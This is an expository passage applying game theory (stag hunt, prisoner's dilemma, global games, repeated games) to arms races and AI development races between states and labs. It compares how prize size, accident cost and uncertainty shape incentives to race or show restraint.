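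4. Each further round of the same reasoning raises the bar by another third of a point, to 0, then 1/3, then 2/3, and so on without end.

No estimate is high enough to meet the threshold in every round of reasoning, so the only equilibrium is for both states to race. A state with an estimate of 5.5 knows that the game is a stag hunt. It also knows that its rival knows this, and that its rival knows that it knows. It still races, because a state with a low enough estimate would race. The possibility of facing that state leads a state with a slightly higher estimate to race too, and the same reasoning repeats up to 5.5. More accurate estimates don't change the result, because the reasoning also holds with a smaller maximum error.

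Fear of being exploited determines whether the chain of reasoning starts, because it raises required trust, p*. A state restrains only if its estimate is above a threshold, which changes by 2p* − 1 points per round. If required trust is 9/10, the threshold rises by 0.8 points per round. If required trust is below one half, the threshold falls and the argument fails. Acharya and Ramsay study a case in which required trust is one third and both states' estimates contain errors. They find an equilibrium in which states restrain whenever their estimates are more than about 2.2 times the maximum error.

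In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proved that when players in a two-by-two game observe the payoffs with a little noise, this kind of reasoning forces both to make the risk-dominant choice as the noise shrinks towards zero. If governments behaved this way, a small drop in S from just above 1 to just below it would take them from mutual restraint to a mutual race, even though the game would still be a stag hunt.

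The result depends on three conditions. There must be some possible estimate at which a state is sure that racing is best, or the chain cannot start. The estimates must be private, and a state with a high estimate must think it likely enough that its rival's is lower. In the example that probability is one half, and it must exceed one third. If a state had good reason to think its own estimate was on the low side, the chain could break.

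Because of this last condition, one half isn't a universal threshold. Acharya and Ramsay also give an example in which errors only make the situation look safer than it is. In that example, their condition for unravelling can hold only if required trust is above about 66%.

It is also hard to believe that any government reasons through dozens of these steps. Acharya and Ramsay present the chain as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how their counterparts see them, not as a literal account. They think the model suits the period before the First World War better than the period before the Second. The uncertainty before the First was about military technology, whereas before the Second, Germany wanted to overturn the existing order.

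### Doubts about the rival's motives

Baliga and Sjöström reach a similar result from a different kind of uncertainty. Each government in their model knows all the payoffs except the other government's cost of building new weapons. This cost can be political or moral as well as financial, and the two governments' costs are independent.

If neither government builds, both get 0. A government with cost c gets m − c if it builds alone and −c if both build. If it holds back while its rival builds, it loses d. Its greed is therefore m − c and its fear is d − c. A government whose cost is below m will build whatever its rival does. Any other government would prefer that neither side builds, but would build if it were sure its rival would.

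Suppose each government's cost is between 0 and 10, with a 20% chance of being in the lower half of that range and an 80% chance of being in the upper half, spread evenly within each half. If m is 0.1, only 0.4% of governments would build regardless. Those few governments make building worthwhile for governments with slightly higher costs, which makes it worthwhile for others in turn.

If d is 12, this process soon stops, and the chance that a government builds stays below 1%. If d is 30, the chance rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, then 1.5%, then 2.1%, and keeps growing until every government builds. This happens because governments have more to lose by being the only one to hold back, not because they are greedier.

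For every government to build, however rare the aggressive ones are, the distribution of costs must meet what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. For every possible cost c, d times the probability that a government's cost is c or lower must be at least c. The example meets this condition once d reaches 25. A higher d always makes the condition easier to meet, but the process can still stop before every government builds if low-cost governments are rare enough.

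For a tiny chance of aggression to make an arms race certain, each government must also be unsure of the other's cost. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, one-sided doubt was enough to end restraint, but only because the chance of a bad rival was larger than a normal state could accept.

Jervis suggested that such spirals happen partly because leaders don't understand them. Baliga and Sjöström show that governments can understand the problem perfectly and still be unable to escape it, at least if they can't talk to each other.

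Whether talking helps depends on what the governments are unsure about. Even a government that plans to build wants its rival to hold back, so every government has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless find an equilibrium in which talk is informative. Governments with middling costs care most about matching the rival's choice, and they reveal themselves by sounding hawkish. If both sides sound hawkish, neither builds. If only one does, both build. If both sound peaceful, both usually hold back, because few governments have costs low enough to build anyway. When such governments are rare enough, talking reduces the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero.

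In Acharya and Ramsay's model, the uncertainty concerns a fact that affects both states, and governments don't vary in this useful way. If only one state can speak, no finite set of messages makes restraint possible. Letting both speak doesn't help either if each has two possible messages and restraint is only slightly better than racing when the rival shows restraint. Acharya and Ramsay don't know whether some richer form of communication would work.

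### When a mutual race is worse than falling behind

Fear can also shrink and become negative, because it depends on P as well as S. In the first matrix, making a mutual race more dangerous lowers P. As P falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5, required trust falls from 2/3 to 1/2 to 1/3, and it reaches zero at P = 0. If P falls further, the game becomes harmony, and neither state needs to trust the other, because joining a race would only make things worse.

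A risk of disaster has this effect only to the extent that a state's own racing adds to it, for example if competition makes both states cut corners.

With positive greed, the same fall in P leads to chicken. Let T = 5, R = 4, S = 0 and P = −1. Restraint is now the better choice only if

p ≤ (S − P) / ((S − P) + (T − R))

which is one half in this case. Confidence in the rival has the opposite effect from the one it has in a stag hunt. A state that is sure its rival will restrain should race, and a state that expects its rival to race should restrain. Building trust could therefore make racing more tempting.

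A more destructive mutual race makes both states more cautious. If P is −9, each should race only if it is more than 90% sure that the other will restrain. Chicken also has an equilibrium in which both states choose at random, each restraining with a probability equal to this threshold. In that equilibrium, they both race 25% of the time when P is −1 and 1% of the time when P is −9, but the race is then nine times as bad.

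### Telling greed from fear

A race driven by greed looks the same from outside as one driven by fear. States driven by greed want to race, while states driven by fear race only because they doubt that the other will restrain itself. To tell the two apart, an observer would need to know what each state would do if it were certain of the other's restraint, and neither state has that certainty while both are racing.

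The rival has the same problem, and racing out of fear can make it worse. Suppose a state thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is bad, expects a normal rival to restrain, and knows that it mistakes restraint for racing one time in ten. If it then thinks it sees the rival racing, Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formula raises the chance of a bad rival from 10% to about 53%. In the first matrix, a normal state restrains only if that chance is at most 1/3. A single false alarm could therefore make it race, and its rival would then have real racing to interpret.

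Each side may also believe that it is only reacting. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give an example from a 2022 security conference. The American defence secretary said that US policy on Taiwan hadn't changed and that China's apparently had, while the Chinese defence minister said that others, not the mainland, were trying to change the status quo.

The diagnosis matters because the two failures seem to call for opposite responses. Baliga and Sjöström note that during the Cold War, people who blamed wars on mutual distrust wanted the United States to be conciliatory so that the Soviet Union wouldn't misread its motives, while those who blamed undeterred aggressors wanted it to be tough. Conciliation leaves a state exposed to a greedy rival, but toughness can confirm the suspicions of a rival that is only afraid.

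Fear of being exploited can also make a state want to exploit its rival. The claim that a falling S never produces a prisoner's dilemma assumes that the other payoffs stay fixed. Charles Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, points out that a state that wants only security may see value in expanding at the expense of a greedy adversary if this would make it safer, which would give it the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma. Similarly, a government that expected its rival to abuse any future lead in AI might want to win the race even while the rival was holding back, which would push T above R. Glaser reports that some game theorists objected to letting a state's payoffs depend on what kind of adversary it faces, and he agrees that a better treatment would need a multi-period game.

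## How models of an AI race tie greed and fear to the stakes

The examples so far mostly changed one payoff and held the others fixed. In models of an AI race, the payoffs depend on a few features of the race, such as how much the winner gets and how bad an accident would be. Changing one feature therefore changes several payoffs at once, and greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) often move together.

Models of this kind go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Success is worth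 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up has to cut its own to s − Δ to overtake it. The runner-up would then expect a payoff of s − Δ instead of (1 − e)s, which is an improvement only if Δ is less than es. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.1 and maximum enmity (e = 1), that is a safety level of 0.1, or a 90% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.2. If the teams are evenly matched, Δ is 0 and neither takes any precautions.

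In this model, a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a rival it hates. Two newer models let the disaster be much worse than losing, and they replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between restraint and racing. Both can produce a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma.

### One prize and one shared accident cost

The simpler of the two models comes from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Two states choose once, at the same time, whether to race or hold back. One of them is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The first to develop it gets payoff A and the other gets payoff B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one races,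 the state that holds back still comes first with probability x, which is below 50%.

If either state races, both also pay a cost c. This shared accident cost covers the loss of control over AI, its misuse to make weapons, and instability between great powers. The four payoffs are:

- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Subtracting gives

fear = P − S = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

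greed = T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c = fear − c

Racing raises a state's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x whatever the rival does, from 0.5 to 1 − x against a restrained rival and from x to 0.5 against a racing one. Coming first instead of second is worth A − B, the first-mover advantage. Greed and fear therefore both include the racing edge, (0.5 − x)(A − B). They differ because racing against a restrained rival exposes a state to an accident loss it would otherwise avoid, while a state with a racing rival faces that loss whether or not it races.

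In a stag hunt, required trust is fear / (fear + R − T). Here R − T is c − fear, so the formula shrinks to

required trust = fear / c

A state that restrains always gives up the racing edge, and it avoids the accident cost only if its rival restrains too.

If A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.3 and c = 2, then R = 6, T = 5.6, P = 4 and S = 2.4. Racing adds 20 percentage points to a state's chance of winning an advantage worth 8, so fear is 1.6. Greed is −0.4, and required trust is 80%. In the table, the prize and the cost change while x stays at 0.3.

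| | A | B | c | Fear | Greed | Required trust | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 80% | stag hunt |
| Winner gets more | 14 | 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.4 | no level is enough | prisoner's dilemma |
| Both get more | 14 | 6 | 2 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 80% | stag hunt |
| Winner gets more, accident costs more | 14 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | −0.6 | 80% | stag hunt |
| Accident costs more | 10 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | −2.4 | 40% | stag hunt |
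| Accident costs less | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | no level is enough | prisoner's dilemma |

A larger first-mover advantage raises greed and fear by the same amount, while a larger accident cost lowers greed and doesn't change fear. The larger accident cost still makes restraint easier, because each side needs less trust in the other.

### Whether the prize or the danger grows faster

Mutual restraint is always better than a mutual race by c, so deadlock can't occur. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the racing edge is larger than c and a stag hunt when it is smaller. Abraham and colleagues state the same condition.

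With x at 0.3, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the first-mover advantage exceeds five times the accident cost. If more powerful AI raises both by half, as in the fourth row of the table, required trust stays at 80%. If the advantage instead doubles to 16 while the accident cost rises by half to 3, the edge is 3.2 and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the advantage rises by half to 12 and the cost doubles to 4, they remain in a stag hunt and required trust falls to 60%.

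The size of the prize matters less than how unevenly the states would share it. In the third row, AI is worth 4 more to both the winner and the loser, and nothing about the choice changes. Forecasts of AI's total economic value are therefore of little use for judging greed unless they also estimate how much of that value the loser would miss.

The edge also depends on how much speed a racer gains by cutting corners. If cutting corners worked better, so that x fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the edge in the starting example would rise from 1.6 to 2.4, the same increase as when the advantage grows from 8 to 12. If cutting corners hardly helped, with x at 0.45, the edge would be 0.4 and the required trust only 20%.

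In this model, making racing safer can leave states worse off. Suppose technical progress halves the loss from accidents from 2 to 1, as in the last row. Two states that were already racing gain, because P rises from 4 to 5. But if the two states were restraining, their stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and each state's payoff falls from 6 to 5.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a milder version of this effect among AI companies. In its model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable, and the starting scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their pace, that chance would fall to 63%. But the labs speed up in response, so it falls only to 66%.

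Gan also separates two reasons why the labs go faster than they would under a common rule. They compete for the prize, and each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. Both reasons are present in the RAND model. When one state races alone, the prize only changes hands, and the two states together lose 2c, but the racing state counts only its own c. If it counted the full 2c, greed in the second row of the table would be 2.4 − 4 = −1.6 instead of 0.4.

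In Gan's starting scenario, the contest accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. That figure is an average over the two orders in which the two causes can be removed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for 44%. These shares illustrate the mechanism and aren't measurements of the industry, because Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race at an assumed speed.

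### Two thresholds for the cost of losing control

The model by Roussel and colleagues, which the discussion of greed used for its example of two states racing towards superintelligence, has a richer account of danger. As before, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Three other quantities matter:

- C is the harm from uncontrolled AI, relative to the value of a safe win. It can be larger than 1. The earlier example held it at 1.
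- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, which combines things like computing power, research progress and GDP.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a given advantage in capability or speed shifts the odds of winning.

Racing has the same effect as an extra 0.15 of capability, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, compared with no chance if it wins after pausing. When the two states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, a state that races alone wins about 82% of the time. The chance of catastrophe is then 15% of 82%, or about 12.3%, compared with 15% if both race.

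For each state, Roussel and colleagues calculate two values of C. Their cooperation threshold is the value above which the state pauses if its rival pauses, which is where greed reaches zero. Their unilateral break threshold is the value above which the state pauses even if its rival races, which is where fear reaches zero. For evenly matched states with σ at 0.1, the paper's formulas give approximately

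greed = 0.3176W − 0.1226(1 + C)

fear = 0.2699W − 0.0274(1 + C)

The first term in each line is the gain from a better chance of winning. Racing adds about 32 percentage points to that chance in both cases. The term is slightly smaller for fear because the winner's advantage matters only if the racing rival would have kept control of its AI, which happens 85% of the time. The second term is the extra chance of catastrophe, multiplied by what a safe winner would lose in one. Starting a race adds about 12.3 percentage points of risk, while joining one the rival has already started adds only about 2.7.

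A larger winner's advantage therefore raises both greed and fear, much as it does in the RAND model. A higher cost of losing control lowers both, but greed falls about four and a half times as fast as fear.

| W | C | Greed | Fear | Required trust | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.09 | 0.08 | 48% | stag hunt |
| 0.7 | 1 | −0.02 | 0.13 | 85% | stag hunt |
| 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.22 | no level is enough | prisoner's dilemma |
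| 1 | 2 | −0.05 | 0.19 | 79% | stag hunt |
| 1 | 4 | −0.30 | 0.13 | 31% | stag hunt |
| 1 | 10 | −1.03 | −0.03 | none | harmony |

At W = 1, greed reaches zero at C = 1.59 and fear at C = 8.86. At W = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.29 and 3.93. A cost of 1 lies between the two thresholds when W is 0.5 and below both when W is 1, so raising W from 0.5 to 1 turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the lower half of the table, the danger grows while W stays fixed, and the states return to a stag hunt, then need less and less trust, and finally need none.

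More technological uncertainty reduces the incentive to race. If σ doubles to 0.2, a lone racer wins only 68% of the time, and at W = 1 the thresholds drop to 0.76 and 2.16. With C at 1, this would turn the prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and when it might arrive. But in the formulas one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects the contest.

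### Four worlds

With unequal states there are four thresholds, two for each. Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable:

- Safe Harmony: both states pause.
- Trust: a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in a stag hunt.
- Preemption: a mutual race is the only stable outcome. This world includes the prisoner's dilemma, but it also includes cases where only one state has positive greed.
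- Subversion: the leader pauses and the laggard races.

A lead increases the laggard's greed and reduces the leader's. Suppose Δ and σ are both 0.1, so that the leader wins 73% of the time if both states make the same choice. Racing alone raises the laggard's chance of winning from 27% to 62%, but raises the leader's only from 73% to 92%. The laggard also risks catastrophe less, at about 9% compared with the leader's 14%, because a reckless state causes a catastrophe only if it wins.

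At C = 1, the laggard's greed becomes positive once W passes about 0.53. For evenly matched states, the threshold is 0.77. The leader's greed stays negative even at W = 1. So at W = 0.6, the leader would match a pause, but the laggard wouldn't. The leader's fear is still positive, so it races too.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency among human participants, who were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind.

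The paper's formulas give these ranges of C for each world when W is 1 and σ is 0.1:

| Lead (Δ) | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | never | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | never | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | below 1.35 | never | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to cut corners peaks when the states are evenly matched, but by their formulas a small lead is worse. A mutual pause between evenly matched states becomes stable once C passes 1.59. With a lead of 0.1, C must pass 2.79, because the trailing state requires a higher C to stick to a pause. Racing is the only stable outcome over the widest range of C when the lead is about 0.13, and that range extends to about 3.1.

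With a larger lead, the leader can pause alone without falling behind. Racing adds 0.15 to capability, so a laggard that is 0.1 behind can overtake a paused leader, but one that is 0.2 behind stays slightly behind. With a lead of 0.2, the leader still wins 62% of the time while pausing. If it cares enough about avoiding catastrophe, it will pause even though this improves the laggard's odds, because racing would add to the danger. The result is Subversion.

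A lead also narrows the range of C in which trust matters. At Δ = 0.1 and C = 5, the laggard still has positive fear, so it would race if it expected the leader to race. But the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard can work this out, so mutual restraint is the only equilibrium. One state's lack of fear can therefore prevent a race, as long as neither state is greedy.

### Why only one of the models leads to harmony

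In the RAND model, each state races if it expects its rival to, no matter how large c is. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a high enough C keeps a state from racing even if it expects its rival to. The results differ because the models assign the danger differently.

In the RAND model, a single racing state imposes the full accident cost on both states. A second racer adds no danger and improves its own chance of coming first, so joining a race is always worthwhile and fear is always positive. In the other model, the danger depends on the winner's choice. A state that stays out of the race has some chance of winning safely, which it gives up if it joins. Joining adds only 2.7 percentage points of risk, but if C is high enough, that outweighs any advantage from winning.

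Changing this one rule in the RAND example, while keeping A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, shows how much depends on it.

| When the states pay the accident cost | Fear | Greed | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 if either races | 1.6 | −0.4 | stag hunt |
| 2 if the winner raced | 1.0 | 0.2 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 6 if the winner raced | −0.2 | −2.6 | harmony |
| 2 if one races, 4 if both race | −0.4 | −0.4 | harmony |
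| 1 if one races, 4 if both race | −1.4 | 0.6 | chicken |

The prize is the same in every row, and the first two rows also have the same accident cost. The game therefore depends partly on whether the danger comes from the first state to cut corners, from whoever wins, or from the pressure that two racing states put on each other. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results would change if a second racer added to the risk. In the last row, a lone racer is fairly safe and a mutual race is very dangerous, so the game is chicken instead of harmony.

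Under the original rule, harmony requires reversing part of the contest. Abraham and colleagues suggest that restraint could make a state more likely to come first (x above one half), or that coming second could be better than coming first (B above A). Either one alone makes fear negative. They consider the first unrealistic for AGI but the second plausible, since a follower might benefit from the leader's efforts.

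The RAND model can't produce chicken when c is positive, although its appendix also says that the two reversals together could. Chicken requires positive greed and negative fear, but in this model greed is lower than fear whenever c is positive. Under the model's payoffs, the two reversals cancel out. With x = 0.7, A = 2, B = 10 and c = 1, for example, T is 6.6, R is 6, P is 5 and S is 3.4, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

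### When the race has already begun

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* seems to contradict both models. It concludes that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy AGI, because the leader and the follower suffer equally, so the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison between them.

Suppose a working AGI is worth 3 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other state. Deployment costs 1 and carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses 20. A state that deploys first expects 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 20 − 1, or −2.6. A state that waits while its rival deploys expects −4. Deploying is therefore better by 1.4, even though the state would be better off if neither deployed. If each state lost 40 in a catastrophe, the payoffs would be −6.6 and −8, and deploying would still be better by 1.4. The paper calls the range of values in which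 states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and this range widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

This comparison assumes the rival will deploy if the state doesn't, so it measures fear, and the accident cost cancels out of fear in the RAND model too. The two models differ on whether the rival might hold back. The paper explains that Abraham and colleagues study states that have yet to choose, while its own model takes the opponent's acceleration as the default. A state in a stag hunt will also race if it is certain its rival will, however much it dreads an accident. The cancellation therefore shows that shared danger may not stop a race that both sides take for granted, though it may still affect whether they start one.

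It also requires the danger to be the same whoever deploys. If a government thinks its rival is more careless than it is, the expected loss from an accident no longer cancels out and can push it to race. In the example, suppose the government puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it deploys first and at 30% if its rival does. Waiting is now worth −6, so deploying is better by 3.4 instead of 1.4. If the catastrophe is a loss of 40, the difference grows to 5.4. The paper calls this extra motive a "saviour premium". Two governments can both have it, though at most one can be right that its rival is the more dangerous.

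### Other assumptions that affect the result

In the RAND model, the two states agree about the prize and the danger. If they disagreed about the danger, whether restraint could last would depend on the less worried state. In the starting example, a state that puts the accident cost at 2 has greed of −0.4, while one that puts it at 1 has greed of 0.6, which is enough to start a race. Convincing one government of the danger isn't enough if the other still puts the accident cost below 1.6.

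Better information about teams' capabilities can make disaster more likely. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when two teams have maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1.5, the chance of disaster is 25% if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, 50% if each knows only its own, and about 52% if both are public. Teams that know they are close to a rival have the most reason to cut corners on safety. Roussel and colleagues expect that uncertainty about who is ahead would also make a pause more stable in their model, but they haven't worked it out.

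Their figure of 15% for the risk from racing affects both thresholds. With evenly matched states, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give:

| Risk if the winner raced | Greed reaches zero at | Fear reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | C = 2.93 | C = 5.16 |
| 15% | C = 1.59 | C = 8.86 |
| 30% | C = 0.58 | C = 21.27 |

A higher assumed risk makes starting a race less attractive. It also makes staying out of one harder because, under the model's assumptions, a state that takes more risk moves faster, so a paused state facing such a rival is less likely to win. As a result, the stag hunt becomes more common, while the prisoner's dilemma and harmony both become less common.

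Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In these surveys, the median forecast of human extinction is often around 5%, and 38% to 51% of respondents see at least a 10% chance of outcomes about that bad. Those forecasts cover the overall risk from AI, but the model should use only the extra risk that comes from racing instead of pausing. That could be much smaller, or larger if a pause really did make AI safe.

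The RAND model assumes that somebody will certainly build AGI, but dropping this assumption wouldn't necessarily change the game. If the chance were only 50% whatever the states did, every payoff would be half as large and the game would stay the same. It could change only if racing also affected whether anyone built AGI.

The single prize matters more. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model by Armstrong and colleagues to firms that promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. The losers also value what the winner's donations pay for, so the promise narrows the gap between winning and losing, and firms choose more safety. The same reasoning applies to two states. In the RAND example with A = 14 and B = 2, a transfer of more than 1 from the winner to the loser would bring the first-mover advantage below 10 and turn the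 prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt. For this to work, the loser would have to believe that a state with a decisive lead would make the transfer.

Adding competitors tends to make a race more dangerous. In Gan's model, labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and the maximum of 95% when there are four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. A race between two governments could be faster than a two-player model predicts if each has several companies racing at home.

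In both models, the states choose only once. Abraham and colleagues also have a version with many rounds, in which what the states earn before AGI arrives can help sustain restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that low risk can force perpetual racing even when players can respond to each other's past behaviour. In the two-country model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

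## What growing stakes do when the game is repeated

Mutual restraint cannot be an equilibrium if greed is positive and the two states choose only once. It can survive if they choose repeatedly, because a state that races now may lose its rival's restraint later.

Suppose both states follow a plan called grim trigger, in which each restrains until either has raced, and then races forever. Let δ be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with the present one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round counts as much as 9 now. A government has a low δ if it is impatient or thinks the game may end before the next round.

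A state that keeps restraining gets R in every round, which is worth R / (1 − δ) in total. A state that races gets T now and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP / (1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if δ is no lower than

minimum weight = (T − R) / (T − P)

In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, the minimum weight is 1/3. S doesn't appear in the formula because a state that trusts its rival to follow the plan never expects to be the only one showing restraint.

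### When restraint is also the safer bet

A government may suspect that its rival will race whatever happens. If so, grim trigger earns S in the first round and P from then on. With the same payoffs and δ = 0.75, the two plans give these average payoffs per round, with later rounds counting for less:

| | B follows grim trigger | B always races |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows grim trigger** | 4, 4 | 1.5, 2.75 |
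| **A always races** | 2.75, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

Although each round is a prisoner's dilemma, the choice between plans is a stag hunt. Greed falls from 1 to −1.25 because a state can exploit its rival for only one round before the rival retaliates, and fear falls from 2 to 0.5 for the same reason. The required trust is 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.25), or about 29%.

Following grim trigger is risk dominant if required trust is at most one half, which takes a δ of at least

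safe-bet weight = 1 − (R − P) / (T − S)

In the example this is 0.6, well above the minimum weight of 1/3. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) also argues for a stricter standard than the minimum weight, and derives that standard from axioms for choosing between equilibria.

The fraction in the formula is Rapoport's K-index, so raising T by 2 increases the safe-bet weight as much as lowering S by 2 does. The minimum weight depends on T but not on S.

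| Payoffs | Greed | Fear | Minimum weight | Safe-bet weight | Required trust at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5, S = 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 29% |
| T = 5, S = −7 | 1 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 64% |
| T = 7, S = 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 40% |

As in the one-shot stag hunt, growing fear only raises the trust needed for restraint, while growing greed can rule restraint out. At δ = 0.5, the states in the last row would race however much they trusted each other, but those in the middle row could still hold back if each were 90% sure that the other would.

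### Which threshold predicts cooperation

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 laboratory studies with 2,415 participants. In the repeated games, pairs played a prisoner's dilemma that continued after each round with a known probability, which served as δ. When a game ended, the players started another, so they could learn from experience.

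By their seventh game, 14% of players cooperated in the first round if δ was below the minimum weight, and 49% if it was above. For the safe-bet weight, the figures were 16% and 56%. When δ lay between the two weights, so that cooperation was an equilibrium but not the safer bet, players cooperated about as rarely as people do in one-shot games.

In one of the pooled treatments, δ was 0.75 and fear was eight times as large as R − P. The minimum weight was only 0.5, but the safe-bet weight was 0.9, and players cooperated very little. Blonski and colleagues found more direct evidence that fear matters. When they changed S, which doesn't affect the minimum weight, cooperation changed too.

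In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, the same two economists, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), show in more detail how the thresholds work. They had 266 students play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, with T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and varied R and the chance of another round. The last column gives the share of players who cooperated in the first round, averaged over all the games.

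| R | δ | Minimum weight | Safe-bet weight | Required trust | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.82 | no level is enough | 10% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 81% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 72% | 19% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 38% | 39% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 27% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 16% | 85% |

Required trust predicts cooperation better than either threshold does. In the fourth row, most players defected even though cooperating was the safer choice. Nearly everyone cooperated only when required trust was very low.

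As players gained experience between the early and later games, cooperation rose from 47% to 71% in the groups where it was the safer bet, but fell from 31% to 22% in those where it was an equilibrium and not the safer bet.

These results are hard to apply to governments because they depend on players' experience, and governments will not get dozens of practice runs at an AI race. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the pooled data to estimate the effect of raising the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90% in a game with modest greed and fear. In a player's fifteenth game, cooperation rises from 20% to 81%. In the first game, it rises only from 49% to 62%. So beginners cooperate fairly often even when another round is unlikely, but a high chance of another round encourages them much less than it encourages experienced players.

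Many real players use tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move and so allows cooperation to resume, whereas grim trigger retaliates forever. This doesn't affect the safe-bet weight, because the two strategies play the same way against a player who always races.

### Stakes that grow from round to round

In a one-shot game, multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the states' incentives. In a repeated game, the timing of the increase matters. If all payoffs grow by 20% per round, a state should act as if its δ were 1.2 times as high. A δ of 0.3 is too low for restraint in the original example, but with this growth it counts as 0.36, which is above the minimum weight of 1/3. A δ of 0.5 counts as 0.6, which just reaches the safe-bet weight. Evenly growing stakes therefore make restraint easier, because a state that races today risks a more valuable future, while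 evenly shrinking stakes make restraint harder.

The result is different if only greed grows. Suppose R = 4, P = 2, S = 0 and δ = 0.4, and T rises by 0.5 per round until the sixth round and then stays constant.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 3.25 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 4.75 | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| Greed | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Retaliation lowers a state's payoff by 2 in every later round, a loss worth about 1.33 now at this δ. From round 6 on, greed exceeds that loss, so no threat can stop either state from racing. Since both will race in round 6 whatever happens, neither has anything to lose later by racing in round 5. The threat would have been enough in round 5 if both states could have counted on restraint afterwards. The same reasoning removes the threat from round 4, and then from round 3.

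The unravelling stops at round 3. In rounds 1 and 2 greed is negative, so a state does worse by racing against a restrained rival than by restraining itself too, even without a threat. These rounds are stag hunts, and both states can restrain themselves even though they know the agreement will collapse in round 3. They still need to trust each other, and the required trust is 73% in round 1 and 89% in round 2.

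This example limits how far T rises because, if T became large enough, the states could do better by taking turns racing alone than by racing together. The prospect of losing that arrangement could then sustain some restraint.

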